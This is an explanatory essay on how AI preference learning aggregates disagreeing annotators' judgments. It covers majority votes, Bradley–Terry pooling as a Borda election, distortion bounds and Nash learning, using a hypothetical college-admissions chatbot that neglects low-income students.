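In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined how detectors handle posts on which annotators disagree. They used HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the 15,383 posts in the training set. In the test set, they disagreed on 67.9 per cent of the posts with the majority label "offensive", 50.5 per cent of those with "hate speech" and 35.5 per cent of those with "normal".

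Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6 per cent) were ones that all three annotators considered harmful but could not agree on whether to label hate or offence. Muhumuza and colleagues make this concentration their central finding, and it exceeds the third that an even spread over the three pairs of labels would give. But at least one annotator chose "normal" for each of the other 545 posts, so disputes about whether a post was harmful at all were more common. Those disputes may also matter more to the people a post targets.

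HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels, and Muhumuza and colleagues used these highlights to check whether boundary disputes were just misreadings. For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words that both had highlighted by the number that either had highlighted. Among pairs who chose different labels, this ratio exceeded one half in 58.2 per cent of cases, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that the annotators noticed the same content but had different thresholds for calling it hate. The evidence is not conclusive, because a short post may contain only one slur, which a careless annotator would highlight too.

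The researchers then trained three detectors, all based on BERT, an older language model that takes little computing to adapt for classifying text. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from soft labels, which keep the proportions of the votes, so two votes for hate and one for offensive become 67 per cent hate and 33 per cent offensive. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. Each output learned to predict that annotator's labels, and the detector's answer was the average of these predictions.

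| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all test posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on hate/offensive boundary posts | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on boundary posts | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

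All three detectors were 22 to 28 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on unanimous ones, and the overall accuracy figures do not show this gap. Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy on disputed posts, and separate heads reduced it. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training cannot repair the damage and that developers have to change how they collect labels.

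That conclusion depends on what counts as a correct answer when annotators disagree. The study appears to score each answer against the majority label, so a detector that always sided with the dissenter would have an accuracy of zero. Low accuracy on disputed posts may therefore mean only that three-person votes are hard to predict. Suppose 60 per cent of possible annotators would call a certain kind of post offensive and 40 per cent would call it hate. Among panels of three that split 2–1, 40 per cent will have a majority for hate. A detector that knew the exact proportions and always answered "offensive" would be right on only 60 per cent of those posts, and no training method could do better. The three detectors scored between 55 and 61 per cent on boundary posts, so they may already have been close to the highest accuracy possible.

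A more direct test of whether minority views affect a detector's output is how often it agrees with the dissenting annotator. The detector trained on majority labels did so on 29.1 per cent of disputed posts, and the other two on about 31 per cent. Keeping annotators' disagreement in the training data therefore did little to change whose view prevailed. For the detector with separate heads, averaging is a likely reason. Each head makes up less than 1 per cent of the average, so a few heads that have learned a minority view barely change the result. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest jury learning, which lets developers choose the make-up of the panel, as the natural next step.

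The training method had a clearer effect on confidence. Majority labels record every post as settled, and the detector trained on them was on average 71 per cent confident in its wrong answers on boundary posts, compared with 49.5 per cent for the one with separate heads. Low confidence can at least prompt a human moderator to review a post, so it preserves some sign of the disagreement. It is unclear how useful that sign is, because the study reports confidence only for these errors, and averaging 106 heads could well reduce confidence on easy posts too.

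With three annotators per post and no demographic data, nobody can tell whether a lone dissenter belonged to the targeted group, had an unusual idea of hate or clicked the wrong button. The dissenter could also have a strong claim, whether she called the post hateful or harmless. If a platform removes hateful posts and leaves offensive ones up, a member of the group under attack may be the only one to call a post hateful. Someone whose community has reclaimed a slur may be alone in seeing a post as harmless, and a detector trained on outsiders' labels would remove her own posts. The results also come from one dataset and one type of model. Muhumuza and colleagues suspect reward models have the same problem, but they did not test any.

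### Predicting the ratings of the people a post targets

In an earlier study, *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried to recover the judgments of the group that a post might harm. They argue that members of that group are usually well placed to judge the harm, both because they would suffer it and because they know most about it. Group members are often a small part of the annotator pool, so a majority label can hide what they think.

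Fleisig and colleagues built a system with two parts. One identifies the groups a post targets. The other predicts how offensive a particular annotator would find the post, on a scale from 0 to 4, using her demographic details and survey answers about her experiences online. The system then selects the annotators who belong to the targeted group and predicts their ratings.

A model given only the text had an average error of 0.88 points when predicting an individual's rating. Adding information about the annotators reduced the error to 0.69. For the average rating among members of the targeted group, the error fell from 0.76 to 0.59. Identifying the targeted groups was harder, and in a check of 100 posts, the system's list was exactly right for 58 per cent and at least partly right for 81 per cent.

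A developer who uses this system can see when the targeted group probably disagrees with everyone else, though the final decision may still go against the group. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sending such posts to human moderators. The ratings are also on a scale, so they carry more information than a yes or no.

However, the system uses identity to decide whose ratings to report, and identity is only a rough guide to how much a person has at stake. Some members of a targeted group will shrug off a post that frightens others, and Fleisig and colleagues themselves warn against treating a group as if it had one opinion. Other people, such as a survivor of domestic abuse who reads a joke about it, have a lot at stake without belonging to any group on the questionnaire.

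The survey did ask whether the annotator had been personally targeted by toxic content, which is closer to a stake. The researchers do not report how well that answer alone predicts ratings. They do report results for whether she had seen toxic content, and a model given only that fact about her had an average error of 0.95, worse than the text-only model. The most useful single fact was whether she thought toxic posts were a problem, with an error of 0.87, followed by her race, with 0.88. Most of the improvement came from combining several facts. A person's opinion of toxic posts may reflect what such posts have done to her, or it may reflect her politics. The predictions could therefore reflect stakes, attitudes or identity, and the study cannot separate them. Even a perfect prediction that she would rate a post "very offensive" would not show how much worse off the post would make her.

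### Majority votes on pairs of responses

Chatbot developers often take the same kind of majority vote on pairs of responses before they fit a reward model. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that Bradley–Terry fitting then produces the same ranking as the Copeland rule, an old voting method that ranks each option by how many others it beats in pairwise majority votes. After the vote, a 3–2 win and a 5–0 win look identical, so only the number of contests each response has won can distinguish it from the others.

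Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with colours in which the pooling method changes the winner. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. Three others prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue beats both red and green by 3 votes to 2, so the Copeland rule puts it first, although two of the five people like it least. If developers instead pool all 15 individual comparisons, red comes first with 7 wins, followed by blue with 6 and green with 2. The Borda scores give the same order.

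Neither method measures how much each person has at stake. If the colours were chatbot responses and blue would seriously harm the two people who put it last, the majority labels would contain no sign of them. Pooling would protect them here, but only because the other three rank red second. If those three ranked green second and red last, blue would come first under both methods.

Xiao and colleagues regard the Copeland rule as an improvement on ordinary pooling. When one response would beat every other in a pairwise vote, the Copeland rule always ranks it first, and pooling sometimes doesn't. They also point out that in practice most comparisons get only one annotator, so the labels are all-or-nothing from the start. These comparisons have no outvoted minority because the developers never asked a second annotator, who might have disagreed.

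One proposal for accommodating people who lose majority votes is to vary a chatbot's responses in proportion to the votes. If three people prefer one response and two prefer another, the chatbot could give the first 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. This seems a fair way to handle matters of taste, but it is less attractive when the majority's favourite would harm someone, because that person would still receive it most of the time.

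### When several responses are acceptable

A vote also makes annotators pick one response even when they would be happy with several. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. "1957" is right for the Federation of Malaya, and "1963" is right if one means the formation of Malaysia, which also included Sabah and Sarawak. A reward model trained to prefer one answer scores the other lower.

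The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot responses to 107 prompts about local culture, language and politics. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses, and each could accept any number of them. On 85 prompts (79 per cent), at least two responses each had majority support. Picking a single winner discards all but one of these. The response in third position won on only 14 prompts, although a majority accepted it on 73.

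The 79 per cent figure is not by itself evidence that different responses appealed to people with different cultural outlooks in Malaysia. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or about 65 per cent. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. The acceptances were probably not random, however, because Chua and colleagues found reasonable explanations among the participants' written comments.

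Whether discarding an acceptable response wrongs anyone depends on who objected to the winner. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted the winning response, and two also accepted another. Dropping the second response lost some variety, but it didn't override any objection to the winner. On 44 of the 107 prompts, however, two or more responses tied for first. If each tied response has one objector, an arbitrary tie-break decides whose objection is overridden.

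Asking annotators which responses they find acceptable can also change which response wins. Suppose two annotators slightly prefer response A but would accept B, and a third accepts only B. A wins 2 to 1 if developers count preferences, but B wins 3 to 2 if they count acceptances, because that count reflects the third annotator's objection to A but not the others' slight preference for it. Acceptability is still a crude measure, since annotators set their own thresholds for rejection, and a rejection counts the same whether the response would annoy the annotator or put her in danger.

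## Bradley–Terry pooling and the college-admissions chatbot

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find more helpful, and some questions involve information about the Pell Grant, a US federal grant for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users get slightly better answers, but low-income students lose information they rely on to plan how to pay for college.

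The case is hypothetical but follows standard practice. A customer's income affects her choice, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the response. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context. If students mentioned their family's income in their questions, the reward model could learn to score the grant highly for those who need it, but it can't tell who they are when income goes unmentioned.

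Suppose 80 of every 100 customers have high incomes and gain 1 each from the other content, while the 20 with low incomes gain 10 each from reading about the grant. This is Profile 1, where all three moral views favor the 20. Unlike a majority vote, Bradley–Terry pooling keeps every answer, so one might expect it to do better.

### Fitting scores to choices

Bradley–Terry pooling gives each response a score, *r*, and turns scores into predictions. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers response *a* to response *b* is

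P(*a* over *b*) = exp(*r*(*a*)) / [exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*))]

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power of *x*. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that the higher-scoring response wins 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95 per cent.

To find the scores, developers minimise a loss, which is a measure of how badly the predictions fit the data:

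Loss = the sum, over all comparisons, of −log P(chosen response over rejected response)

A comparison adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave the annotator's choice a high probability, and a lot if it gave that choice a very low one.

The formula makes sense for one person who answers the same question many times. She wavers when she finds two responses about equally good and answers consistently when she much prefers one, so the gap reflects how strongly she feels. The gap means something else when developers pool many people's answers.

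For a single pair, the grant response and the other content, let *g* be the gap in favour of the other content. If 80 per cent of customers choose the other content, the slope of the average loss with respect to *g* is P − 0.8, where P is the predicted share. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, so the best fit predicts exactly 80 per cent. Then exp(*g*) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so *g* = ln 4, or about 1.39.

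This calculation ignores how much each person has at stake. The gap is ln 4, or about 1.39, whether the 20 customers would mildly like to hear about the grant or cannot go to college without it. With two responses, pooling is majority rule, but it keeps the margin. A developer can recover the 80 to 20 split from the gap, but not from a majority label.

This assumes that people always choose the response they prefer. If they choose less consistently when they care less, the data contain some information about how strongly they care. Suppose each of the 80 cares so little that she picks the other content only 62 per cent of the time, while the 20 pick the grant every time. The other content then wins about half the comparisons, and the majority's lead disappears. But this effect is limited, because someone who already picks the grant every time cannot pick it more often if she needs it ten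 times as much.

### Why the scores follow Borda scores

With more than two responses, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda score, the average share of people who prefer a response to another in the comparison set. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for an ideal case with unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score. The proof uses only the slope from the two-response case.

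1. Pick a response, *y*, and consider how the loss changes as its score rises. Each rival *z* contributes the predicted share of people who prefer *y* to *z*, minus the actual share.
2. At the best fit these contributions add up to zero, for every response. So the average win rate that the model predicts for *y* equals the average win rate in the data, which is its Borda score.
3. Count each response's match against itself as half a win, which changes no ranking. The predicted average for *y* then depends on *y* only through its own score, and it always rises when that score rises.
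4. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, and the reverse.

If a response wins every comparison, its best-fit score is infinite, so developers usually add a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later found it independently. More recently, researchers realised that chatbot developers have been running a Borda election. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training on preferences amounts to this even when the designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine them.

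Full aggregation averages how much welfare each person gains from a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score used in a Borda election averages percentiles, meaning the share of the other responses that each person likes less. However much a response would help or harm someone, it can rank no higher than the top of her list and no lower than the bottom, so very large stakes count for less than they would in a sum. The researchers note that this can be a good thing, because a chatbot that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

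They also identify conditions under which pooling ranks responses by average welfare after all. Roughly, people's departures from the average must be independent from one response to the next and have the same spread and shape for every response. This is plausible if annotators agree about what they want and differ only through noise. It fails for the Pell Grant, where most people are slightly below the average and a few are far above it. Any response that matters enormously to a small group will have a lopsided distribution like this, so the guarantee gives out for strong minority claims in particular. (No other method can fill the gap in general, because comparisons alone do not determine average welfare.)

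### How later training enlarges the gap

In the idealised case described earlier, the chatbot's last stage of training multiplies the base model's odds of giving one response over another by exp(β × the gap in reward). The base model is the chatbot before this stage, and a smaller penalty for drifting from it means a larger β.

If the base model is equally likely to give either response, a gap of ln 4 becomes odds of 4 to the power of β:

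| β | Odds in favour of the majority's response | How often the chatbot mentions the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% (once in 1,025) |

At a β of 5, a tester who read a thousand answers would have a better than one-in-three chance of never seeing the grant. The 20 customers still have a small effect on the reward model, but almost none on the finished chatbot. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard training can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. It attributes the effect to the penalty, which both keeps the chatbot close to the base model and keeps its answers varied. The paper proposes a separate control for each.

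Narrower majorities need a larger β to dominate, but with no penalty, any lead is enough. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of annotators who split 51 to 49. A chatbot that only maximises reward will then always give the majority's response.

The base model also matters, because it is rarely neutral between two responses. If it is nine times as likely to produce the other content as the grant, then at a β of 1 the odds against the grant are 36 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If it is nine times as likely to mention the grant, the trained chatbot still mentions it 69 per cent of the time. When these researchers drew random pairs of responses from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the base model often gave one response nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more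 even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since longer texts are usually less probable, so how often a chatbot gives a minority's preferred response can depend on that response's length.

Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that the chatbot gives each response as often as the reward model predicts people would prefer it. The first version made OPT-1.3B produce text far from natural language. A revised version applies the full bonus only to responses to which the base model gives a reasonably high probability, and it reduced the mismatch between the chatbot and the reward model by 29 per cent for Llama and 41 per cent for OPT. With a perfect match, the admissions chatbot would mention the grant in one answer out of five instead of one in 1,025, but most low-income students who ask once would still not be told about it.

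### When a third response changes the winner

With three responses, pooling can protect a minority that a majority vote would not, as in the earlier colour example. Suppose the company compares essay advice (A), an overview of college costs that covers the grant (B) and a bare list of the grant's rules (C). This time, 60 high-income customers rank them A, B, C, and 40 low-income customers rank them B, C, A.

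| | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: essay advice | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: overview of costs | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: list of rules | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A wins both its majority contests, so the Copeland rule would rank it first, but pooling ranks B first. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these figures puts B about 0.3 above A. That gap predicts that 58 per cent of customers prefer B to A, but the actual figure is 40 per cent. A developer could recover the vote from the scores when there were only two responses, but can't with three.

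If the company leaves C out of the comparisons, A beats B by 60 to 40 and comes first, even though nobody has changed her mind about A or B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* reports a test of this reversal on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The researchers trained it on 2,048 simulated choices based on their colours example, which has the same pattern of preferences. The trained model almost never gave the minority's favourite when there were two colours, but gave it almost every time when they added a third.

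*Jackpot!* treats this as a defect, since the third option should be irrelevant to a choice between the other two. But C does provide some information, because the low-income customers like A less than a bare list of rules, which suggests that A is of little use to them. Switching from A to B moves each of the 60 down one place in her ranking and each of the 40 up two, and the 80 places gained outweigh the 60 lost. Borda scoring is thus a form of full aggregation that uses places in a ranking as a proxy for stakes.

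But the length of a "place" depends on which responses the company happened to sample. With the original split of 80 to 20, the majority loses 80 places in total by moving from A to B, so each of the 20 has to gain more than four for B to win. That takes at least four responses like C, which everybody ranks below B and only the low-income customers rank above A. With three, A and B tie. Whether low-income students hear about the grant therefore depends on how many mediocre responses about it were in the sample. With the same four responses, B would win even if these students barely cared about the grant, because the size of their need doesn't affect the result.

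### Near-duplicate responses

The four responses could be four wordings of the same list of rules, and language models readily produce such rewordings. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a near-copy of an existing response can substantially change the scores from standard Bradley–Terry fitting, even though the copy reveals almost nothing new about what people want.

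They use the prompt "Describe Paris" to illustrate the problem. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers trained one reward model on an original set of comparisons and another on a set with extra near-copies. Descriptions about romance had the highest average score in the first model and descriptions about art had the highest in the second, although the simulated annotators had the same tastes in both cases.

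They solve this by weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other in the sample. In their simplest illustration, three responses sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third gives that pair a combined weight of 0.42, while the other two weights change little, to 0.34 and 0.24. In the Paris study, weighting kept the average scores for the three topics roughly the same with and without copies.

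Procaccia and colleagues chose the Paris case to show the effect, and they say that nobody yet knows how common it is in real data. Their fix also won't reliably help minorities. In the 80/20 case, it would probably remove the protection that four copies of C provided, because together the copies would count for little more than one response.

It also depends on a measure of which responses are close to each other, and the proof assumes that annotators value close responses about equally. Two answers that differ by one sentence about the Pell Grant may be nearly identical by this measure, even though that sentence may be the only part that matters to a student who needs the grant.

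### The incentive to misreport

Because third responses affect the result, an annotator can sometimes get her way by lying about them. Voting theorists have long known this about the Borda rule, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward modelling has the same problem. If 21 of the 60 customers who rank A, B, C claim to prefer the bare list of rules (C) to the overview (B), B's win rate against C falls from 100 to 79 per cent. B's Borda score then drops to 59.5 per cent, just below A's 60, so the majority's favourite, A, wins.

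To do this on purpose, the 21 would need to know which responses were competing and roughly how everyone else would answer. A paid annotator who sees one pair at a time is unlikely to know this and has little reason to try, but an organised group of customers might have both the knowledge and the motive.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied annotators who want to steer the finished system. They analysed two methods designed for annotators with differing preferences and found that annotators could gain by misreporting under both. In the worst case they construct for one of the methods, a single annotator makes the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating her interest in a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. They also prove that if a method never gives any of *k* annotators a reason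 to lie, there are cases in which it achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fitting a separate reward to each annotator and taking the median, with some caution about uncertain estimates. Under additional assumptions, this removes most of the incentive to lie and approaches the best average welfare as the number of annotators and the amount of data grow. The median resists exaggeration because it stays the same when someone already above it reports a higher value, or someone already below it reports a lower one. For the same reason, it cannot give extra weight to the low-income student who truthfully reports an enormous stake.

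### Reversing a unanimous preference

Pooling respects unanimity in the ideal case. If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response does at least as well against every third response and wins the direct contest, so its Borda score is higher. But a real reward model can't store a separate score for every response. It computes scores from shared parameters, so an adjustment that improves one score changes others.

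*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a small example of the resulting limits. Three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, and the reward must be that feature multiplied by some weight. Suppose the feature is length and everybody likes the medium-length answer best. A positive weight ranks the longest answer first, a negative weight ranks the shortest first, and a weight of zero ties all three, so no weight makes the medium answer the sole winner.

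In that example no permitted reward would satisfy everyone. A theorem by Ge and colleagues, which Halpern and colleagues summarise, is more worrying because fitting can go wrong even when a good reward is available. It concerns rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sketches the construction, which uses six responses in two groups of three. Two of the responses have almost identical features, and every annotator prefers the same one. Some weights would rank all six as the majority wants, but fitting the Bradley–Terry model produces different weights, which rank the unanimously preferred response below its near-identical counterpart.

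This happens because all the comparisons have to share the same weights. A pair of responses with nearly identical features has very little effect on the loss compared with a pair of very different ones, however firmly people agree about it. All hundred customers might prefer the answer with the correct deadline for the grant, and the fitted model could still score the other higher because of a slight difference in tone. The customers' claims don't conflict here, so the result would be wrong on every moral view considered so far.

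More flexible reward models can still get a unanimous preference wrong. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), this can happen with polynomials of any fixed degree, even with three annotators and two features, and a similar result holds for simple neural networks of any fixed width. These are worst-case results, so they do not show how often large reward models make this mistake.

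The little evidence from real data covers only linear rewards. Nasipuri and colleagues developed a fitting method that penalises the reward function for each unanimous or majority preference it contradicts. On a dataset that recorded each annotator's choices, it produced 16 per cent fewer contradictions than ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting, so the ordinary method made at least some avoidable errors. The 16 per cent figure combines unanimous and majority preferences, and the unanimous ones may be a small part of it.

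### Practical success and broad acceptability

Pooling has produced useful chatbots despite these problems, and Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. Most comparisons have only one annotator. When all of them do, a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest fitted reward, so pooling does not overrule a majority the way it did with A and B.

This defence relies on the standard of majority rule and offers little to the low-income students, since the one customer who judges each pair will have a high income four times out of five. The defence may also rest on too optimistic a view of how reward models learn. In the Paris study, each response had only one data point, yet near-copies still changed the result, presumably because the network generalised from one response to similar ones.

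Another defence is that the departures from majority rule are desirable. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours responses acceptable to many people over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. This seems a sensible aim for a chatbot that has to serve the whole public. Critics complain that the rule rewards blandness, but a bland answer is often better than one a large minority finds useless.

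Pooling can miss such compromises. Suppose the company adds one to the original pair: the majority's favourite response followed by a single line about the Pell Grant, with a link. The 80 high-income customers rank it second, behind the same response without the extra line, and the 20 low-income customers rank it second, behind the full response about the grant. Its Borda score is 50 per cent, the average of the 20 per cent of people who prefer it to the majority's favourite and the 80 per cent who prefer it to the minority's. The majority's favourite scores 80 per cent and wins.

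Yet the extra line might take a tenth of a point from each of the 80 and give nine points to each of the 20. The losses would total 8 points and the gains 180, and the 20 would also have the largest individual stakes. Pooling still ranks the compromise second, because the company asked its customers only which response they preferred.

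## Measuring how strongly people prefer a response

We need to know how large the stakes are, whether we add them up or compare them one at a time. A single comparison does not show this. People probably waver more when they care less, so a large set of comparisons contains some information about strength, but not enough to determine which response does the most good.

### Different populations, identical data

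Suppose each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and makes her own choices according to a Bradley–Terry model. She picks response *x* over response *y* with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−η × [*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)]))

where η measures how consistently people choose. (It has nothing to do with β, which controls the chatbot's last stage of training.) If η is about 4.6, someone choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the best one 99 per cent of the time. Someone with a tenth as much at stake picks her favourite 61 per cent of the time.

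This probability rises more slowly as the stake grows. A stake of 0.1 raises it 11 percentage points above one half, and a stake of 1 raises it 49 points, so a stake ten times as large has only about four times the effect on the data. Developers therefore can't work out the average stake from the share of people who chose each response, as they could if the probability rose in a straight line with the stake.

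In a hypothetical population of 1,000 users of the college-admissions chatbot, 187 gain 1 from the grant response and 813 gain 0.1 from essay advice. Each response wins almost exactly half the comparisons, although the grant response would produce a total gain of 187 and essay advice 81. In a second population, 187 users gain 1 from essay advice and 813 gain 0.1 from the grant response. The comparisons again split almost evenly, but essay advice does more good. If each user answers once, the company cannot distinguish the two populations however many users it asks. As Halpern and colleagues explain, such pairs of populations exist whenever the probability doesn't rise in a straight line.

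More consistent annotators can make the problem worse. Suppose that, in the original 80/20 split, the 80 each gain 0.1 from their preferred response and the 20 each gain 1 from theirs. When η is 4.6, the grant response wins 51 per cent of comparisons. Doubling η while keeping the stakes the same lowers this to 43 per cent, so the other response wins. This happens because the majority now picks its slight favourite more reliably, while the minority already picked its own almost every time.

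A company could avoid this by asking each person the same question many times and estimating her stake from how often her answer changes, but she would probably remember her first answer and repeat it.

### How much welfare a pooling rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what this missing information costs. They compare the average welfare that a pooling rule achieves with the best average welfare possible:

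Distortion = the largest value, over all populations, of (best achievable average welfare ÷ average welfare under the rule)

Distortion is calculated for unlimited data, so it excludes losses from small samples. A distortion of 1 means the rule always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case it does half as well as possible.

The idea comes from voting theory, where the results are bleak. If people always choose the response they prefer, the Borda rule has infinite distortion, because the data look the same however little the winning side gains. Wavering makes a finite limit possible. But when each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

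(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

which is about 2.34 when η is 4.6. The proof extends the example of the 1,000 users to a large number of responses. A minority badly needs one response, everybody else slightly prefers all the others, and every comparison is a coin flip. The rule can only guess which response the minority needs, and with enough responses it will almost always guess wrong.

Bradley–Terry pooling, which ranks responses by Borda score, does worse than this limit. With no penalty for drifting from the base model, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 5.5 when η is 4.6. With a penalty, its worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with η, and has no upper bound if developers choose the two responses in a pair in a correlated way.

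A small example shows how the penalty can lower average welfare. Suppose 95 of every 100 customers gain 1 from a critique of their own essay, 0.25 from general essay advice and nothing from a guide to the grant. The other five gain 1 from the guide and nothing from the rest. Nearly all the comparisons set the critique against one of the other two responses. With η at 4.6, general advice beats the critique 5.4 per cent of the time and the guide beats it 5.9 per cent of the time, so the guide gets a higher reward than general advice. This matters only if the chatbot doesn't write critiques. If the base model almost never writes them and the penalty stops it from learning to, training steers it towards the guide instead of general advice, and average welfare is 0.05 instead of 0.24.

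Not everyone would call that a mistake. Claim-by-claim comparison also favours the guide over general advice, because five people have 1 at stake and nobody else has more than 0.25. Distortion measures how far a rule falls short by the standard of full aggregation, so a rule with a perfect distortion of 1 would still choose A in Profile 2, where 98 people with 1 at stake each outweigh two people with 10 each.

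Later work makes pooling look better on average welfare. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the base model tends to write. If the two match, and developers cap extreme rewards before the last stage of training, the worst-case loss grows only in proportion to η, the slowest growth any rule can achieve. In the essay example, a base model that almost never wrote critiques would rarely have supplied one for comparison. Developers may therefore avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons on their own model's responses, but they have less assurance if they reuse another model's data.

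### A game between two chatbots

Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative to Bradley–Terry pooling that doesn't assign each response a single score. It treats training as a game between two policies, where a policy is a rule for how often to give each response. Both policies answer the same prompt, and a randomly chosen person picks the better answer. A policy's payoff is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, and training aims to find a policy that no rival can beat on average. In practice, developers approximate this policy by having a model play against versions of itself.

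The solution is sometimes a mixture of responses. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one, so any policy that always gives the same response loses to another. A policy that gives each response a third of the time cannot lose on average. Voting theorists call this mixture a maximal lottery. If one response beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery gives that response every time.

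Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion any rule can guarantee, 2.34 when η is 4.6, and that this holds with or without a penalty for drift. Because no rival beats the Nash policy, it wins at least half its comparisons against the policy with the highest average welfare. The rest of the proof turns that win rate into a statement about welfare. If a person has utility *u* for one response and *v* for another, her probability of choosing the first satisfies

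P − 1/2 ≤ η × (*u*/4 − *ℓv*)

where *ℓ* is about 0.107 when η is 4.6. Averaged over everyone, the left side is at least zero, so a quarter of the Nash policy's welfare must be at least 0.107 times the best policy's welfare. The best policy can therefore achieve at most 0.25/0.107, or about 2.34, times as much. Pooling compares each response with the average sampled response instead of directly with the best one, so the same argument needs this step twice, which is where the square comes from.

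This guarantee gives minorities little protection. In the earlier example with three responses, pooling chose the overview of costs that covered the grant, although a majority preferred the essay advice to each of the other two responses. Nash learning would always give the essay advice. It makes good use of people's hesitation, but has no other information about what they have at stake. If people never waver, η is infinite and the limit on distortion disappears.

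### Giving different groups different responses

Every rule so far gives all users the same response, or the same mixture of responses. Many chatbots have some information about the user, from her settings or earlier conversations. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses such information to extend the guarantee for Nash learning from the whole population to every group on a list.

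In the simplest example, half the users gain 1 from the first response and nothing from the second, and the other half gain the reverse. If the chatbot picks between the responses with the same probabilities for every user, the average gain is one half. If it knows which response each user prefers, it can give everyone their favourite, and the average gain is 1.

The same solution would work for the admissions chatbot if it could identify which students had low incomes. The 20 would read about the grant and gain 10 each, and the 80 would read the other content and gain 1 each. The students' claims wouldn't compete, so the result would be right under all three moral views.

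Groups usually overlap, which makes the method harder to design. A young woman who works from home can receive only one mixture, but the best mixture for young people may differ from the best for women or for home workers. Training a separate policy for each combination of memberships would avoid this conflict, but ten groups could produce up to 1,024 combinations, most of them with very little data.

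Brodkey and colleagues keep one mixture for each group and give each user a weighted blend of the mixtures for her groups. After each annotator makes her single comparison, the method updates the mixtures and weights for each of her groups. A group gains weight when its own mixture would have done better than the blend. With enough data, no fixed mixture can beat these blends by much on average within any listed group. Each group's distortion, measured against its best fixed mixture, then has the same limit of 2.34 when η is 4.6. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the chatbot is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

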